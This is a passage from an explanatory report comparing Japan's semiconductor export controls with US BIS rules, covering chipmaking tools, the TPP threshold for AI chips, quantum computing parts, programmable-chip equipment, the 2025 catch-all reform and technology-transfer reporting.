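This closed one of the gaps left in 2024. Japan adopted the control almost nine months after the United States, a longer delay than for the tools in the December rule.

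### Design software

The amendment added three kinds of program to the list of controlled technologies. None of the entries has a numerical threshold.

The first covers computer-aided design programs for combining several chips in one package. A program needs a licence if it offers floor planning, which arranges the parts, and can design or simulate the chip and its package together. BIS explains that designers use such simulations to find weakened signals and electromagnetic interference before building the device.

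The second entry covers computer-aided design programs designed or modified for designing or making chips with multi-patterning. With this technique, designers divide a dense layer into several patterns that the factory prints separately. The entry applies regardless of the chip's feature size.

The third covers computational lithography software for DUV masks. Light spreads at the edges of small shapes, so a printed pattern never exactly matches the mask. The software models this distortion and changes the mask to compensate. BIS wrote that such software can let a DUV machine print features smaller than 40 nanometres and help divide patterns for multi-patterning. Earlier US controls covered computational lithography only for EUV.

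The last two software entries and the new entries for measuring tools make it harder for a chipmaker without EUV machines to get better results from its DUV machines.

### The American list of December 2024

CISTEC's *米国が一段と強化した対中半導体関連規制（第3弾）を発表（24.12.31施行）* (2025) counts 21 kinds of equipment and four kinds of software in the BIS rule. The rule's text matches both counts. It adds nine equipment entries under 3B001, the main US heading for chipmaking tools, ten under a new heading, 3B993, and two under another new heading, 3B994. It also adds four entries for particular kinds of software. Exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the new equipment and software controls. The rule also extended US licensing to some tools made abroad.

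BIS divided the tools by how closely it thought they were tied to advanced chips. It considers those under 3B001 to be made specifically for such chips or used only for them. Those under 3B993 and 3B994 also have legitimate uses in older production, so BIS decided that they did not warrant a China-wide licence requirement or a presumption of refusal.

The table pairs each American entry with its Japanese counterpart. The letters refer to entries in Article 6, number 17 of METI's ordinance, and the software numbers to Article 19, paragraph 3. The last column describes how the Japanese entry's technical conditions compare with the American entry's. It does not cover which destinations need a licence.

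| US entry | Tool or software | Japanese entry | Japan compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.3 | Etching to expose TSVs | ア(1) | Same |
| 3B001.c.4 | Etching holes for TSVs | ア(3) | Same |
| 3B001.d.17 | Insulation between wires | キ(3) | Same |
| 3B001.d.18 | Molybdenum and ruthenium deposition | キ(2) | Same |
| 3B001.d.19 and 3B993.d.4 | Insulators for DRAM | キ(5) | Stricter: two metal compounds are enough |
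| 3B001.d.20 | Tungsten contacts | キ(1) | Same |
| 3B001.f.5 and 3B993.f.2 | Imprint lithography | テ | Stricter, but only at exactly 1.5 nanometres |
| 3B001.p.4 | Cleaning with supercritical or sublimation drying | メ | Same |
| 3B001.r | EUV pattern shaping | サ | Same |
| 3B993.b.1 | Plasma doping | コ | Same |
| 3B993.c.2 | Etching deep holes for DRAM | ア(2) | Same |
| 3B993.c.3 | Directional dry etching | カ(2), revised | Same |
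| 3B993.d.3 | Carbon layers | キ(4) | Same |
| 3B993.f.3 | Equipment that speeds up lithography machines | エ | Looser: must also improve resolution and overlay |
| 3B993.o.2 | Millisecond annealing | ユ | Same |
| 3B993.q.1 | Wafer defect inspection | ミ | Same, with a note on laser crystals |
| 3B993.q.2 | Wafer shape, focus and overlay measurement | シ | Same |
| 3B994.b.2 | Other ion implanters | None | Missing |
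| 3B994.q.3 | Optical measurement of non-planar transistors | None | Missing |
| 3D992.b | Multi-chip design software | No. 9 | Same |
| 3D993.b | Multi-patterning design software | No. 10 | Same |
| 3D993.c | Computational lithography for DUV | No. 11 | Same |
| 3D993.d | Software that speeds up lithography machines | None | Missing |

### An example: imprint lithography

Japan has one new entry for imprint machines, with a limit of 4.0 nanometres, while BIS has two. Entry 3B001.f.5 covers machines with an overlay accuracy better than 1.5 nanometres, and 3B993.f.2 covers those above 1.5 and up to 4.0 nanometres.

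A machine accurate to 1.0 nanometre meets the conditions in both countries. Under 3B001.f.5, an American exporter needs a licence to send it to China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A Japanese exporter needs one for every destination.

A machine accurate to 3.0 nanometres also meets the conditions in both countries, but in the United States it falls under 3B993. Under that entry, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer and the use as well as the country. METI makes no such distinction, so the Japanese exporter needs a licence, just as for the more accurate machine.

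At exactly 1.5 nanometres, the Japanese entry applies but neither of the new American entries does, because one requires a figure below 1.5 and the other a figure above it. At 5.0 nanometres, none of the new entries applies.

The gap at 1.5 nanometres matters little in practice, partly because an older US entry, 3B001.f.2, covers any imprint machine that can produce features of 45 nanometres or less. Exporters therefore have to check that entry too before concluding that a less accurate machine needs no US licence.

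### Where the technical conditions differ

The DRAM insulator entries differ more significantly. BIS's text covers tools that inject "more than two" metal compounds, although its own explanation refers to materials that require two. METI wrote "two or more", which fits BIS's explanation better. Japan therefore controls a tool that injects exactly two compounds, but the US, on a literal reading of its text, does not.

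Japan's entry for lithography upgrades is narrower than the American one. BIS covers any equipment designed to raise the output of a listed lithography machine, including an EUV machine, by more than 1 percent. METI's entry covers equipment only if it is for DUV immersion machines and improves their resolution and overlay as well as their output.

Such a kit might still need a Japanese licence as an accessory, because METI's list of chipmaking equipment also covers parts and accessories of listed tools. The heading of 3B993 did not mention components or accessories when BIS created it. The current heading, as reproduced in Base's *ECCN 3B993*, includes those "specially designed" for the listed tools, which brings it closer to METI's list.

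METI did not adopt BIS's separate entry for software that increases a lithography machine's output. Since 2023, Japan has controlled programs for using the lithography machines on its list. That control may cover some of this software, but Japan has no test based on wafers per hour.

The two missing kinds of equipment are both in 3B994. One covers conventional ion implanters for 300-millimetre wafers in three groups:

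- those with a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes and an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts;
- those with a current above 5 milliamperes and an energy below 5 kiloelectronvolts;
- those that control the angle of the beam to within 0.1 degrees.

The first group covers a wide range of currents and energies, so its omission is significant. The other missing entry covers optical tools that measure thin films or very small features on 300-millimetre wafers and have software for non-planar transistors. Chipmakers use them to monitor production of the three-dimensional transistors in advanced chips. BIS limited both entries to equipment for volume production and planned to keep reviewing what belongs under 3B994.

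### How much of the US list Japan adopted

Japan covered all nine of the new tools on the US list under 3B001 and all ten under 3B993, but neither of the two under 3B994. Its control on lithography upgrades is narrower than the US one. Japan also copied BIS's changes to older entries, including those on carbon films and on the vacuum between processing steps.

Japan's licence requirement is broader for many of these tools because the ordinance has no equivalent of the lighter American category. For example, a Japanese company needs a licence to sell a millisecond annealing tool to any foreign chipmaker, even one that makes only older chips. BIS also moved seven existing types of tool from 3B001 to 3B993, including immersion machines with an overlay accuracy between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. METI kept the same licence requirement for immersion machines with overlay accuracies above and below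 1.5 nanometres.

The order of events suggests that Japan followed the United States more directly than in 2024, when METI published its new controls first. This time METI published its draft two months after the BIS rule took effect, and the draft used many of the same unusual thresholds. The two governments had probably discussed the technical definitions beforehand, because two months is a short time to prepare so many. METI issued the final ordinance four months after the BIS rule. The Japanese controls took effect just under six months after the BIS rule, and almost five months after American exporters had to comply.

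## Which chips and quantum parts did Japan add in 2025 and 2026?

Since 28 May 2025, exporters in Japan have needed a licence for the fastest AI chips, for computers containing them, and for several parts and materials used in quantum computers. METI rewrote the chip entry and added modules and equipment containing large programmable chips in an amendment that took full effect on 14 February 2026. Japan has not added high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has controlled since December 2024.

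### The chip entry of May 2025

Japan already controlled exports of fast computers, but its main measure of speed counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the precision that scientific simulations need. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip can be very fast at AI work and still score low on this older measure.

The new entry, as METI set it out in May 2025, had two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

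- its connections to other chips, excluding volatile memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, counting both directions;
- its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, was 6,000 or more.

The first test measured how fast the chip could exchange data with other processors, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. It left out traffic between an AI processor and the working memory beside it because that memory is volatile, meaning it loses its data when the power goes off.

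For the second test, METI counted processor units that execute machine instructions, other digital arithmetic units, analogue units, and combinations of these. It also covered chips that a user could program to reach the thresholds. The entry applies to graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, programmable logic chips and custom chips, among others. Several chips in one package count as a single integrated circuit, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a processor into smaller chips within the package.

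A separate entry covers any computer, electronic assembly or part that contains at least one listed chip. METI also controls the technology for designing, making or using such computers. These rules apply to exports from Japan, wherever the items were made. A Japanese company that moves an American AI server to its own office abroad therefore needs a licence from METI.

### How to calculate TPP

METI changed its definition of TPP in the amendment that took effect in February 2026. The formula in METI's corrected notice is:

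TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the TOPS or teraflops figure on a data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

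A chip reaches 6,000 if it can perform 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 375 trillion at 16 bits. The exporter must use the theoretical peak for "dense" calculations, which METI takes to be the highest such figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Many data sheets also list a figure about twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data.

For example, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the large-server version of its H100. That figure assumes the chip skips zeros, and the rate for dense calculations is half that, or 1,979 trillion. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

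The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. Nvidia made it for China after the October 2022 US rules, and slowed the links between chips to stay below the US limit. The H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other processors over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and 128 over standard PCIe, for a total of 1,028. The H800's NVLink carries only 400, for a total of 528.

Japan's May 2025 entry therefore required a licence for the H100 but not for the H800, although both chips perform the same amount of AI arithmetic. BIS had used the same limit of 600 gigabytes per second in 2022 but dropped it in October 2023 because of chips like the H800, 19 months before METI adopted it.

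### The rewrite of February 2026

METI has now dropped the link-speed test too. Its slides from December 2025 show that the new entry covers any integrated circuit with one or more digital processor units and a TPP of 6,000 or more. The H800 has needed a licence since 14 February 2026.

METI described this change as a revision of wording. CISTEC classed it as a relaxation, because the new text keeps only the first of the four kinds of computing unit in the old text. An analogue AI chip with no digital processor is no longer on the list. But for digital chips, which include all of Nvidia's AI processors, the change tightens the control, because a fast chip with slow links is no longer exempt. METI also removed the list of chip types from its notice, but its Q&A on the amendment, *今回の改正を踏まえて追加・修正する Q＆A* (2026), confirms that the entry still covers all of them.

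Some accounts are out of date. Hamamoto's article on the 2025 amendment, updated in November 2026, still includes the two tests of May 2025 in its list of controlled items. Hamamoto tells companies to check their products again under the February 2026 specifications but does not mention that the link-speed test no longer applies.

According to CISTEC, the new wording came from an agreement among allied and like-minded countries, not from Wassenaar. A mistake in METI's draft suggests that the American text was one of the models. The draft stated that a chip could reach 6,000 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but CISTEC pointed out in its comments that 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The American threshold is 4,800, and BIS illustrates it with the same figure of 300 trillion. METI seems to have adapted BIS's example without changing all the numbers. It corrected the 300 to 375, but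 its December 2025 slides still contained another figure that gives 4,800.

CISTEC also noticed that the draft applied the threshold to each processor unit, when METI presumably meant the whole chip. An AI chip contains many such units, and a manufacturer could have argued that none of them reached 6,000 alone. METI adopted CISTEC's proposed wording.

### Japanese and American thresholds compared

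The US entry for the most advanced chips, as BIS rewrote it in October 2023, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced, non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips. A second tier covers some slower or less dense chips for data centres.

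Japan has no density test and no second tier. The table applies both countries' rules to five Nvidia products, using Nvidia's published specifications. The link speeds include PCIe.

| Chip or card | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Japan, May 2025 | Japan, since February 2026 | US, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
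| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 128 | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| L4 | 1,940 | 64 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed, for its density |

Nvidia's A100, which launched in 2020 and which many companies have used to train large models, falls between the two thresholds. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of almost 40,000, but Japan's new computer entry does not cover it because no single chip reaches 6,000. The older computer entry, based on 64-bit arithmetic, may still cover such a server.

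The L4 is a small data-centre card for running AI models. Its chip measures about 294 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.6. That density puts it on the US list even though its TPP is less than a third of Japan's threshold.

The first version of Japan's entry did not cover the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, because it had no fast link to other processors. Under METI's formula, the card has been on the list since February 2026, so a dealer needs a licence to export a pallet of these cards. A single card may qualify for the exemption for small consignments.

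Every digital chip that meets Japan's threshold also meets the American one. Japan's control is broader only in the destinations it covers, since METI requires a licence for exports to every destination, while the American rule of October 2023 required one for China and a limited group of other countries.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. The US control of December 2024 applies to stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers up to 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

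Japan has no entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). METI's slides on the May 2025 and February 2026 amendments describe each change to the electronics list, and none concerns HBM. The chip entry does not cover it either, because an ordinary memory stack has no processor units. METI does include memory with built-in processors among the chip types, but such a product would be controlled under that entry only if it reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 by itself.

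The original entry in the May 2025 amendment referred to the bandwidth of links to other chips, and METI expressly excluded links to volatile memory. Hamamoto's summary of the amendment mentions "integrated circuits with high memory bandwidth", which could be misread as meaning that HBM is on the list.

Exporters need a licence for HBM when it is part of a listed processor, such as an H100, which contains several stacks. The licence covers the whole package. Stacks sold separately, which a Chinese company needs if it designs its own AI processor, fall under the rules for unlisted goods. Japan does control several of the tools for making HBM, including those that etch the vertical connections through the stack.

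### Coolers, amplifiers and materials for quantum computers

METI put complete quantum computers and cryogenic CMOS chips on the list in September 2024 but left out much of the related equipment. In May 2025 it added cryogenic coolers, a type of amplifier, and specially purified silicon and germanium. Its thresholds for all of these match those BIS introduced in September 2024.

**Coolers.** Engineers usually cool superconducting quantum processors with a dilution refrigerator, which works by mixing two isotopes of helium. A separate machine, often a pulse tube cooler, first brings the system down to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. METI's entry covers both stages:

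- cooling equipment rated to remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at −273.05 °C or below, for more than 48 hours;
- two-stage pulse tube coolers that can stay below −269.15 °C and are rated to remove at least 1.5 watts at −268.95 °C or below.

The first temperature is 0.1 degrees above absolute zero, and the other two are 4.0 and 4.2 degrees above it. The thresholds concern cooling power because every cable and component adds heat to the refrigerator. A processor with more qubits needs more cables and components, so a weak cooler limits the number of qubits. The 48-hour condition excludes equipment that reaches the lowest temperatures only for short periods, which is enough for some physics experiments but not for a computer in regular use.

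**Amplifiers.** To read a superconducting qubit, the computer sends a very weak microwave signal past it and measures how the signal changes. An ordinary amplifier would bury the result in noise. A parametric amplifier can strengthen the signal while adding almost none. METI lists a parametric amplifier if it meets all of these conditions:

- its maker designed it to work below −272.15 °C, or 1 degree above absolute zero;
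- it works at frequencies above 2 and up to 15 gigahertz;
- its noise figure in that range is below 0.015 decibels at −272.15 °C.

Engineers often express amplifier noise as the temperature of an object that would emit the same noise. By the usual conversion, 0.015 decibels corresponds to about 1 degree above absolute zero. The entry includes travelling-wave amplifiers, which work over a wide range of frequencies and so can help read several qubits at once. It does not cover the transistor amplifiers usually placed in the warmer part of the refrigerator, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, because they are not parametric.

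METI now requires a licence to export silicon in which silicon-29 makes up less than 0.08 percent, and germanium in which germanium-73 does. The control also covers wafers with a layer of the purified material and certain compounds used to grow the crystals. Some companies build qubits from single electrons held in silicon or germanium, and the nuclei of these two isotopes are magnetic and disturb the electrons. Natural silicon is about 5 percent silicon-29.

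Unlike the United States, Japan still has no entry for cryogenic wafer probers, which test quantum chips at low temperature while they are still on the wafer. Exporting one from Japan requires a licence only if the machine falls under another entry or the rules for unlisted goods apply.

### Equipment containing programmable chips

A field-programmable logic device (FPLD) is a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after buying it. The best-known type is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Engineers use them in radar, telecoms equipment, chip testers and AI accelerators, often because they need too few copies of a special circuit to justify a custom chip.

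Japan already controlled powerful FPLDs sold as chips. However, METI's notice on the electronics list excludes many listed components if their maker designed them for use in an unlisted product. A company could therefore export a controlled chip without a licence by mounting it on a circuit board or in a machine. The buyer could then reprogram the chip for a different purpose. CISTEC thought METI probably wanted to close this loophole.

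Since 14 February 2026, exporters have needed a licence for a module, electronic assembly or piece of equipment if it contains at least one user-configurable FPLD and has 1.8 million or more lookup-table inputs in total. A lookup table is a small memory that stores the right output for each combination of inputs, and FPLDs build their circuits from large numbers of them. In METI's example, a circuit board carries two chips with 150,000 lookup tables each, and each table has six inputs:

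2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000

This board is exactly at the threshold, and large chips are well above it. AMD's VU9P, which cloud companies have offered to customers for custom computing, has about 1.18 million six-input tables, or roughly 7 million inputs.

METI also changed its notice so that the exclusion for components of other products does not apply to the new entry. The control also covers technology for designing and making the listed equipment, but not programs for that purpose.

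#### What counts as user-configurable

Manufacturers worried about the word "equipment", which CISTEC warned could be read to cover cars and data centres, with their many layers of electronics, as well as ordinary industrial machines. It asked METI to limit the entry to products whose makers disclose the information customers need to reprogram them. Without a connector, a description of its pins and the design of the surrounding circuits, a customer might be able to erase the chip but could not make it do anything useful.

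METI left this condition out of the ordinance, but its notice exempts products in which the FPLD is fixed to perform a specific function. In January 2026, METI explained how an exporter can show this. The product must be designed for one function only, and its manufacturer must not disclose to anyone else the information needed to change the circuits. This is close to what CISTEC had asked for, but companies have to rely on METI's published answer rather than the text of the law.

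A measuring instrument with a secret, permanent configuration should be exempt, but an accelerator card that customers program themselves is not. The exporter still has to find out which chips a product contains and who holds the design information, which may be difficult for a trading company that did not make the product.

Under another of METI's answers, a company that sells several modules as a set counts only the inputs of the largest one. This leaves some room for avoiding the controls, since a set of ten modules with a million inputs each stays below the threshold.

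METI offers the same bulk licences for this equipment, and for the technology to design and make it, as it does for the 23 tools added in 2023.

#### Where the rule came from

The Cabinet approved the amendment on 11 November 2025. In its announcement, METI gave agreements in the international regimes "and so on" as the reason for adding three kinds of goods to the list: peptide synthesisers, certain metal powders and equipment with FPLDs. In seminar slides from the same month, however, METI presented only the peptide synthesisers as following a regime agreement, and placed the metal powders and FPLDs under stronger controls on advanced technology. CISTEC states that the FPLD rule does not come from a Wassenaar agreement.

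The provision has no apparent American model either. The BIS rules of September and December 2024 match many of Japan's other additions but contain no entry of this kind. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, sees "a distinctly Japanese signature" in the provision.

That is probably too strong. CISTEC gives English originals for the new Japanese terms, "user configurable" and "aggregate lookup table input count", which suggests that METI translated them from a text shared with other governments. The European Union also included electronic assemblies with FPLDs in the control list update it adopted in September 2025. The rule looks like another control that a group of countries agreed on outside Wassenaar, this time without the United States publicly taking the lead.

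### The proposal of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 METI opened its next package of amendments for public comment until 18 November. Hamamoto reports that the package covers a cabinet order, a ministerial ordinance and several notices, and leaves the rule on equipment with FPLDs unchanged.

Hamamoto describes only one change to the electronics list, METI's proposal to rename the "sampling oscilloscope" entry "real-time oscilloscope". Engineers use oscilloscopes to observe fast electrical signals in chips. The change may be mostly a matter of wording, since the ordinance already covers only instruments that sample in real time and the Wassenaar list uses the proposed name. METI made a more substantial change to this entry in February 2026, when it released some instruments from control by raising the frequency threshold from 60 to 90 gigahertz.

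As of 6 November 2026, METI had set no date for promulgating the package. In 2025, METI promulgated its changes six weeks after the comment period ended, and the same pace would put the final text at the end of December 2026. Until the new changes take effect, exporters have to classify their chips and equipment under the list of 14 February 2026.

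## What changed for goods that are not on the control list?

Since 9 October 2025, Japanese exporters have had to check for themselves whether buyers in China and most other countries will use certain unlisted goods, including ordinary chips, for conventional weapons. Before then, an exporter needed a licence on these grounds only if METI sent it an inform notice. The reform also lets METI send notices about exports to allied countries and tightens the rules for countries under a UN arms embargo.

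The reform has little effect on sales of chipmaking tools, because the new checks do not cover most of them and still depend on a link to weapons. Since 30 December 2024, a separate scheme has required firms to report to METI before they agree to transfer certain technologies abroad, including those for making photoresists.

### Why METI changed the rules

METI tied the reform to the war in Ukraine. In a November 2025 presentation, it wrote that weapons makers had used Japanese machine tools and electronic components since Russia's invasion. In April 2025 slides, it cited press reports that Russia had bought some of its weapons parts through Group A, the trusted countries then exempt from catch-all control.

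Japan had already banned exports of many civilian goods to Russia. It had also banned exports to 56 military-related organisations in other countries, 31 of them in China. The reform therefore matters mostly for buyers that Japan has not banned and for goods that could reach Russia indirectly.

Besides concerns about Russia, the April 2025 slides mention the growing military use of semiconductors and "military-civil fusion", a term usually applied to China's policy of sharing technology between its armed forces and civilian industry. METI also wanted to treat competing exporters more equally. Under the old system, a company that asked METI about a doubtful sale might receive an inform notice and have to apply for a licence, while a competitor that never asked could ship the same goods without one.

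The Cabinet approved the change on 4 April 2025. The government published it on 9 April and gave exporters six months to prepare.

### Specified goods

Unlisted goods fall under Item 16 of the Export Trade Control Order. The reform split this item in two. Item 16(1) covers "specified goods", which METI considers a high security concern, and Item 16(2) covers everything else apart from food and timber.

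METI defines the specified goods by their Harmonised System (HS) codes, which customs officers use internationally to classify products. An exporter therefore looks up a code instead of comparing a product with technical thresholds.

| Group | HS codes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 8456 to 8461 | Lathes, grinders, laser cutters and similar machines |
| Radar and radio equipment | 8526.10, 8526.91, 8526.92 | Radar, radio navigation and remote control |
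| Integrated circuits | 8542.31, 8542.32, 8542.33, 8542.39 | Processors, memory, amplifiers and other chips |
| Aircraft and spacecraft | 8802.60, 8806, 8807 | Satellites, launch rockets, drones and their parts |
| Navigation instruments | 9014.20, 9014.80 | Instruments other than compasses |
| Inspection equipment | 9027.50, 9030.20, 9030.32, 9030.39 | Optical analysers, oscilloscopes and some electrical meters |

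The chip codes set no minimum performance, so they cover almost any finished chip, from a cheap controller to high-bandwidth memory, which Japan has left off its control list. The reform also applies to technology for designing, making or using specified goods. A Japanese company that teaches a Chinese factory to make ordinary chips must now check for links to conventional weapons, even if the manufacturing process is too old to be on the control list.

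A good no longer counts as a specified good once it becomes part of a product with a different code. METI (2025) confirmed in a Q&A on the reform that exporters classify the finished product, not its parts. A memory chip is therefore a specified good when shipped alone, but usually not when shipped inside a machine. In February 2026, METI closed a similar gap for large programmable chips on the control list, but not for ordinary chips.

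The codes also leave out most equipment for chip factories. They omit heading 8486 (machines for making chips), 9031.41 (optical inspection of wafers, chips and masks) and 9030.82 (electrical testing of wafers and chips). According to Hamamoto's guide, the last group in the table includes semiconductor test and inspection equipment, but METI's codes do not cover tools made specifically for that purpose.

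### The checks on use and user

An exporter of specified goods to China now has to consider two conditions.

First, the exporter needs a licence if the contract or another document it holds states that the goods are for developing, making or using conventional weapons. The same applies if the importer, the user or their agents tell the exporter this.

Under the second condition, the exporter needs a licence if the contract, certain documents named by METI, or a message from the buyer's side shows that the user develops weapons or has done so in the past. These documents include the End User List, which METI expanded on the same day to cover conventional weapons. This condition does not apply if the use and the terms of the deal make it clear that the goods are for something other than weapons.

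Both conditions depend on what the exporter has read or heard, so a vague suspicion does not trigger them. METI recommends that exporters use a 20-point guideline to judge whether a civilian use is clear. The points, which METI revised with the American government's list of warning signs in mind, include whether the buyer explains the use, says where the goods will be installed and asks for the usual training and warranty. METI's example of a purchase without a reasonable explanation is a small bakery that orders several high-performance lasers.

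METI's answers to exporters narrow the conditions further:

- **The user is a single legal entity.** If one division of a company makes weapons, the whole company meets the user condition. A separate company in the same group does not, even if a weapons maker owns its shares or appoints its directors.
- **A military connection does not always mean a licence.** An exporter may discover from a customer's website that it is a defence company and still sell without a licence if the goods are clearly for civilian use.
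- **Use by an army is not enough.** METI counts a vehicle as military only if its design is exclusively for armed forces. An ordinary car that soldiers use for transport does not count unless someone converts it, for example by adding a gun mount.
- **The link to the weapon must be fairly direct.** Components for making a weapon's parts count. Components for building a general-purpose production machine do not, even if a factory later uses that machine to make weapons.

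Under the last answer, a Japanese supplier can sell Chinese toolmakers parts for a general-purpose chipmaking machine without meeting the use condition, even if the supplier knows that one of the machine's buyers makes military equipment.

METI also eased the procedure for some military customers. Companies that hold a special general bulk licence can use it to supply specified goods to the armed forces of India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

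### An example: an inspection tool for a Chinese chipmaker

Suppose a Japanese firm wants to sell a Chinese chipmaker an optical tool that can detect defects as small as 40 nanometres on 300-millimetre wafers. The tool is not on the control list, which covers such tools only if they can detect defects of 21 nanometres or smaller.

Before October 2025, the firm had to take these steps:

1. Compare the tool with the control list and confirm that it was unlisted.
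2. Check the destination. China is not in Group A, so catch-all control applied.
3. Check whether the use or the user had links to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and apply for a licence if the rules required one.
4. Apply for a licence if METI sent an inform notice. Without a notice, the firm had no duty to check for links to other weapons.

The first three steps are the same after the reform. The only change to this sale is that the firm then has to find the tool's customs code. An optical tool for inspecting wafers belongs under 9031.41, which is not among the specified goods, so the new checks do not apply. As before, the firm needs a licence if METI sends a notice.

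The result can differ if the firm sells an optical analyser, which the chipmaker might use to check its process chemicals. If the analyser belongs under 9027.50, it is a specified good, and the firm has to consider the use and the user. The table compares the two products, assuming that the buyer has no links to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

| What the exporter knows | Wafer inspection tool (9031.41) | Optical analyser (9027.50) |
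|---|---|---|
| The buyer makes civilian chips and has no known link to weapons | No licence | No licence |
| The buyer will use the product to make chips for tanks | No licence unless METI sends a notice | Licence needed |
| Another division of the buyer develops weapons | No licence unless METI sends a notice | Licence needed unless the use is clearly civilian |
| The buyer's parent company develops weapons, but the buyer does not and its use is civilian | No licence unless METI sends a notice | No licence unless METI sends a notice |
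| METI has sent a notice about the sale | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The second row shows how much the outcome depends on the code. An exporter that knows its wafer inspection tool will help make chips for tanks doesn't have to apply for a licence unless METI requires one, which METI can do only after it learns about the sale.

The firm may check the conditions in any order. METI suggests that exporters with many customers and few products start with the codes, because they can then skip the conventional-weapons checks for goods outside the specified group. An exporter whose customers raise no concern does not have to look up the code.

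### Exports through allied countries

Before the reform, METI could not require a licence for unlisted goods going to Group A countries, even if it suspected that the buyer would send them on to Russia. It can now require one by sending the exporter an inform notice, whether the concern is conventional weapons, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles. Exporters to these countries still do not have to make the use and user checks themselves.

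METI could use this power if, for example, a dealer in South Korea planned to resell Japanese chips to a Chinese weapons maker. METI's advisory panel wanted such notices to be a last resort. It expected METI to cooperate first with the export control authority of the country concerned by sharing information about suspicious buyers.

Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, all important in the chip trade, are not in Group A. METI could already send notices about sales to these places, and exporters of specified goods must now also make their own checks.

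### Countries under UN arms embargoes

The rules are strictest for countries under a UN arms embargo. Exporters already had to check whether buyers there would use any unlisted goods, apart from food and timber, for conventional weapons. According to METI's outline of the amendments, exporters must now also check whether the user develops or has developed weapons. These checks are not limited to certain customs codes, so they would apply to the wafer inspection tool in the example.

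China is not under a UN arms embargo, so this part of the reform does not affect sales to Chinese chipmakers. The American and European arms embargoes on China do not count for this purpose.

### How far the reform reaches Chinese chipmaking

Hamamoto says the reform extended Japan's semiconductor controls to ordinary products as well as the most advanced ones. This is fair for chips and the knowledge needed to make them, but much less so for the tools. A Chinese factory without known links to weapons can still buy unlisted Japanese equipment without a licence, even to make advanced chips. The United States, by contrast, requires licences for many goods going to advanced chip factories in China, even without evidence of a weapons use.

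METI's strongest power over unlisted tools is still the inform notice, which predates the reform and does not depend on customs codes. But METI can issue one only where it sees a risk that someone will use the goods for weapons.

### Reporting transfers of technology

In April 2024, METI's advisory panel recommended a separate scheme for technology. METI can tighten controls on goods when it discovers a military use, but it cannot take back what a foreign company has already learned. The company may also change its business or owners years after a transfer that looked harmless.

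The scheme covers technologies that other countries want and in which Japan has a strong or indispensable position. METI's panel saw little need to control technology that buyers can easily find elsewhere or develop themselves. METI published the rules on 30 October 2024, and they initially covered ten technologies. Three are closely related to chipmaking, and METI's notice defines them as follows.

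The photoresist entry covers technology for designing or making light-sensitive coatings optimised for wavelengths of 248 nanometres or less, so it includes resists for both older deep-ultraviolet machines and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones.

In sputtering, ions hit a block of metal called a target and knock off atoms, which form a thin film on the wafer. The entry on sputtering target materials covers only technology for purifying non-ferrous metals for the wiring of chips made with EUV machines. It applies to the stage at which a producer turns raw material into an ingot or, if there is no ingot, mixes and synthesises the powder.

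The electron microscope entry covers technology for designing or making any scanning or transmission electron microscope. Unlike the control-list entry for microscopes that image chips, it has no performance threshold.

The other original entries include ceramic capacitors and radio-frequency filters, which electronics makers use in phones and many other devices.

#### Which transfers firms must report

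A firm must file a one-page report before it signs a transfer contract. The rule applies to transfers to any country outside Group A, so it covers India and Taiwan as well as China. METI requires the report only for transfers that help someone abroad make or develop products, such as moving production to a subsidiary, setting up a joint venture or teaching a contract manufacturer.

The reporting requirement does not apply to exports of the products themselves. A Japanese company must file a report before it agrees to teach a Chinese chipmaker how to make photoresist, but not before it sells the chipmaker photoresist. Exports of unlisted photoresist still fall under the ordinary catch-all rules.

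The notice exempts published information and transfers that are only for inspection, testing or quality assurance. METI also exempts licensing agreements that involve no direct technical instruction. Technology on the control list falls outside the scheme because it already needs a licence.

*Japan Adds Permanent Magnets, Perovskite Solar Cells and Six More Items* (Hamamoto, 2026) highlights METI's answers on existing projects. If a technology is added to the scheme after a joint venture has started, the Japanese partner does not have to report what it has already shared, but it may have to report a new drawing or process recipe, even for an improvement it considers minor. The scheme also covers transfers to a wholly owned subsidiary and transfers by a university during joint research.

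#### What METI can do after a report

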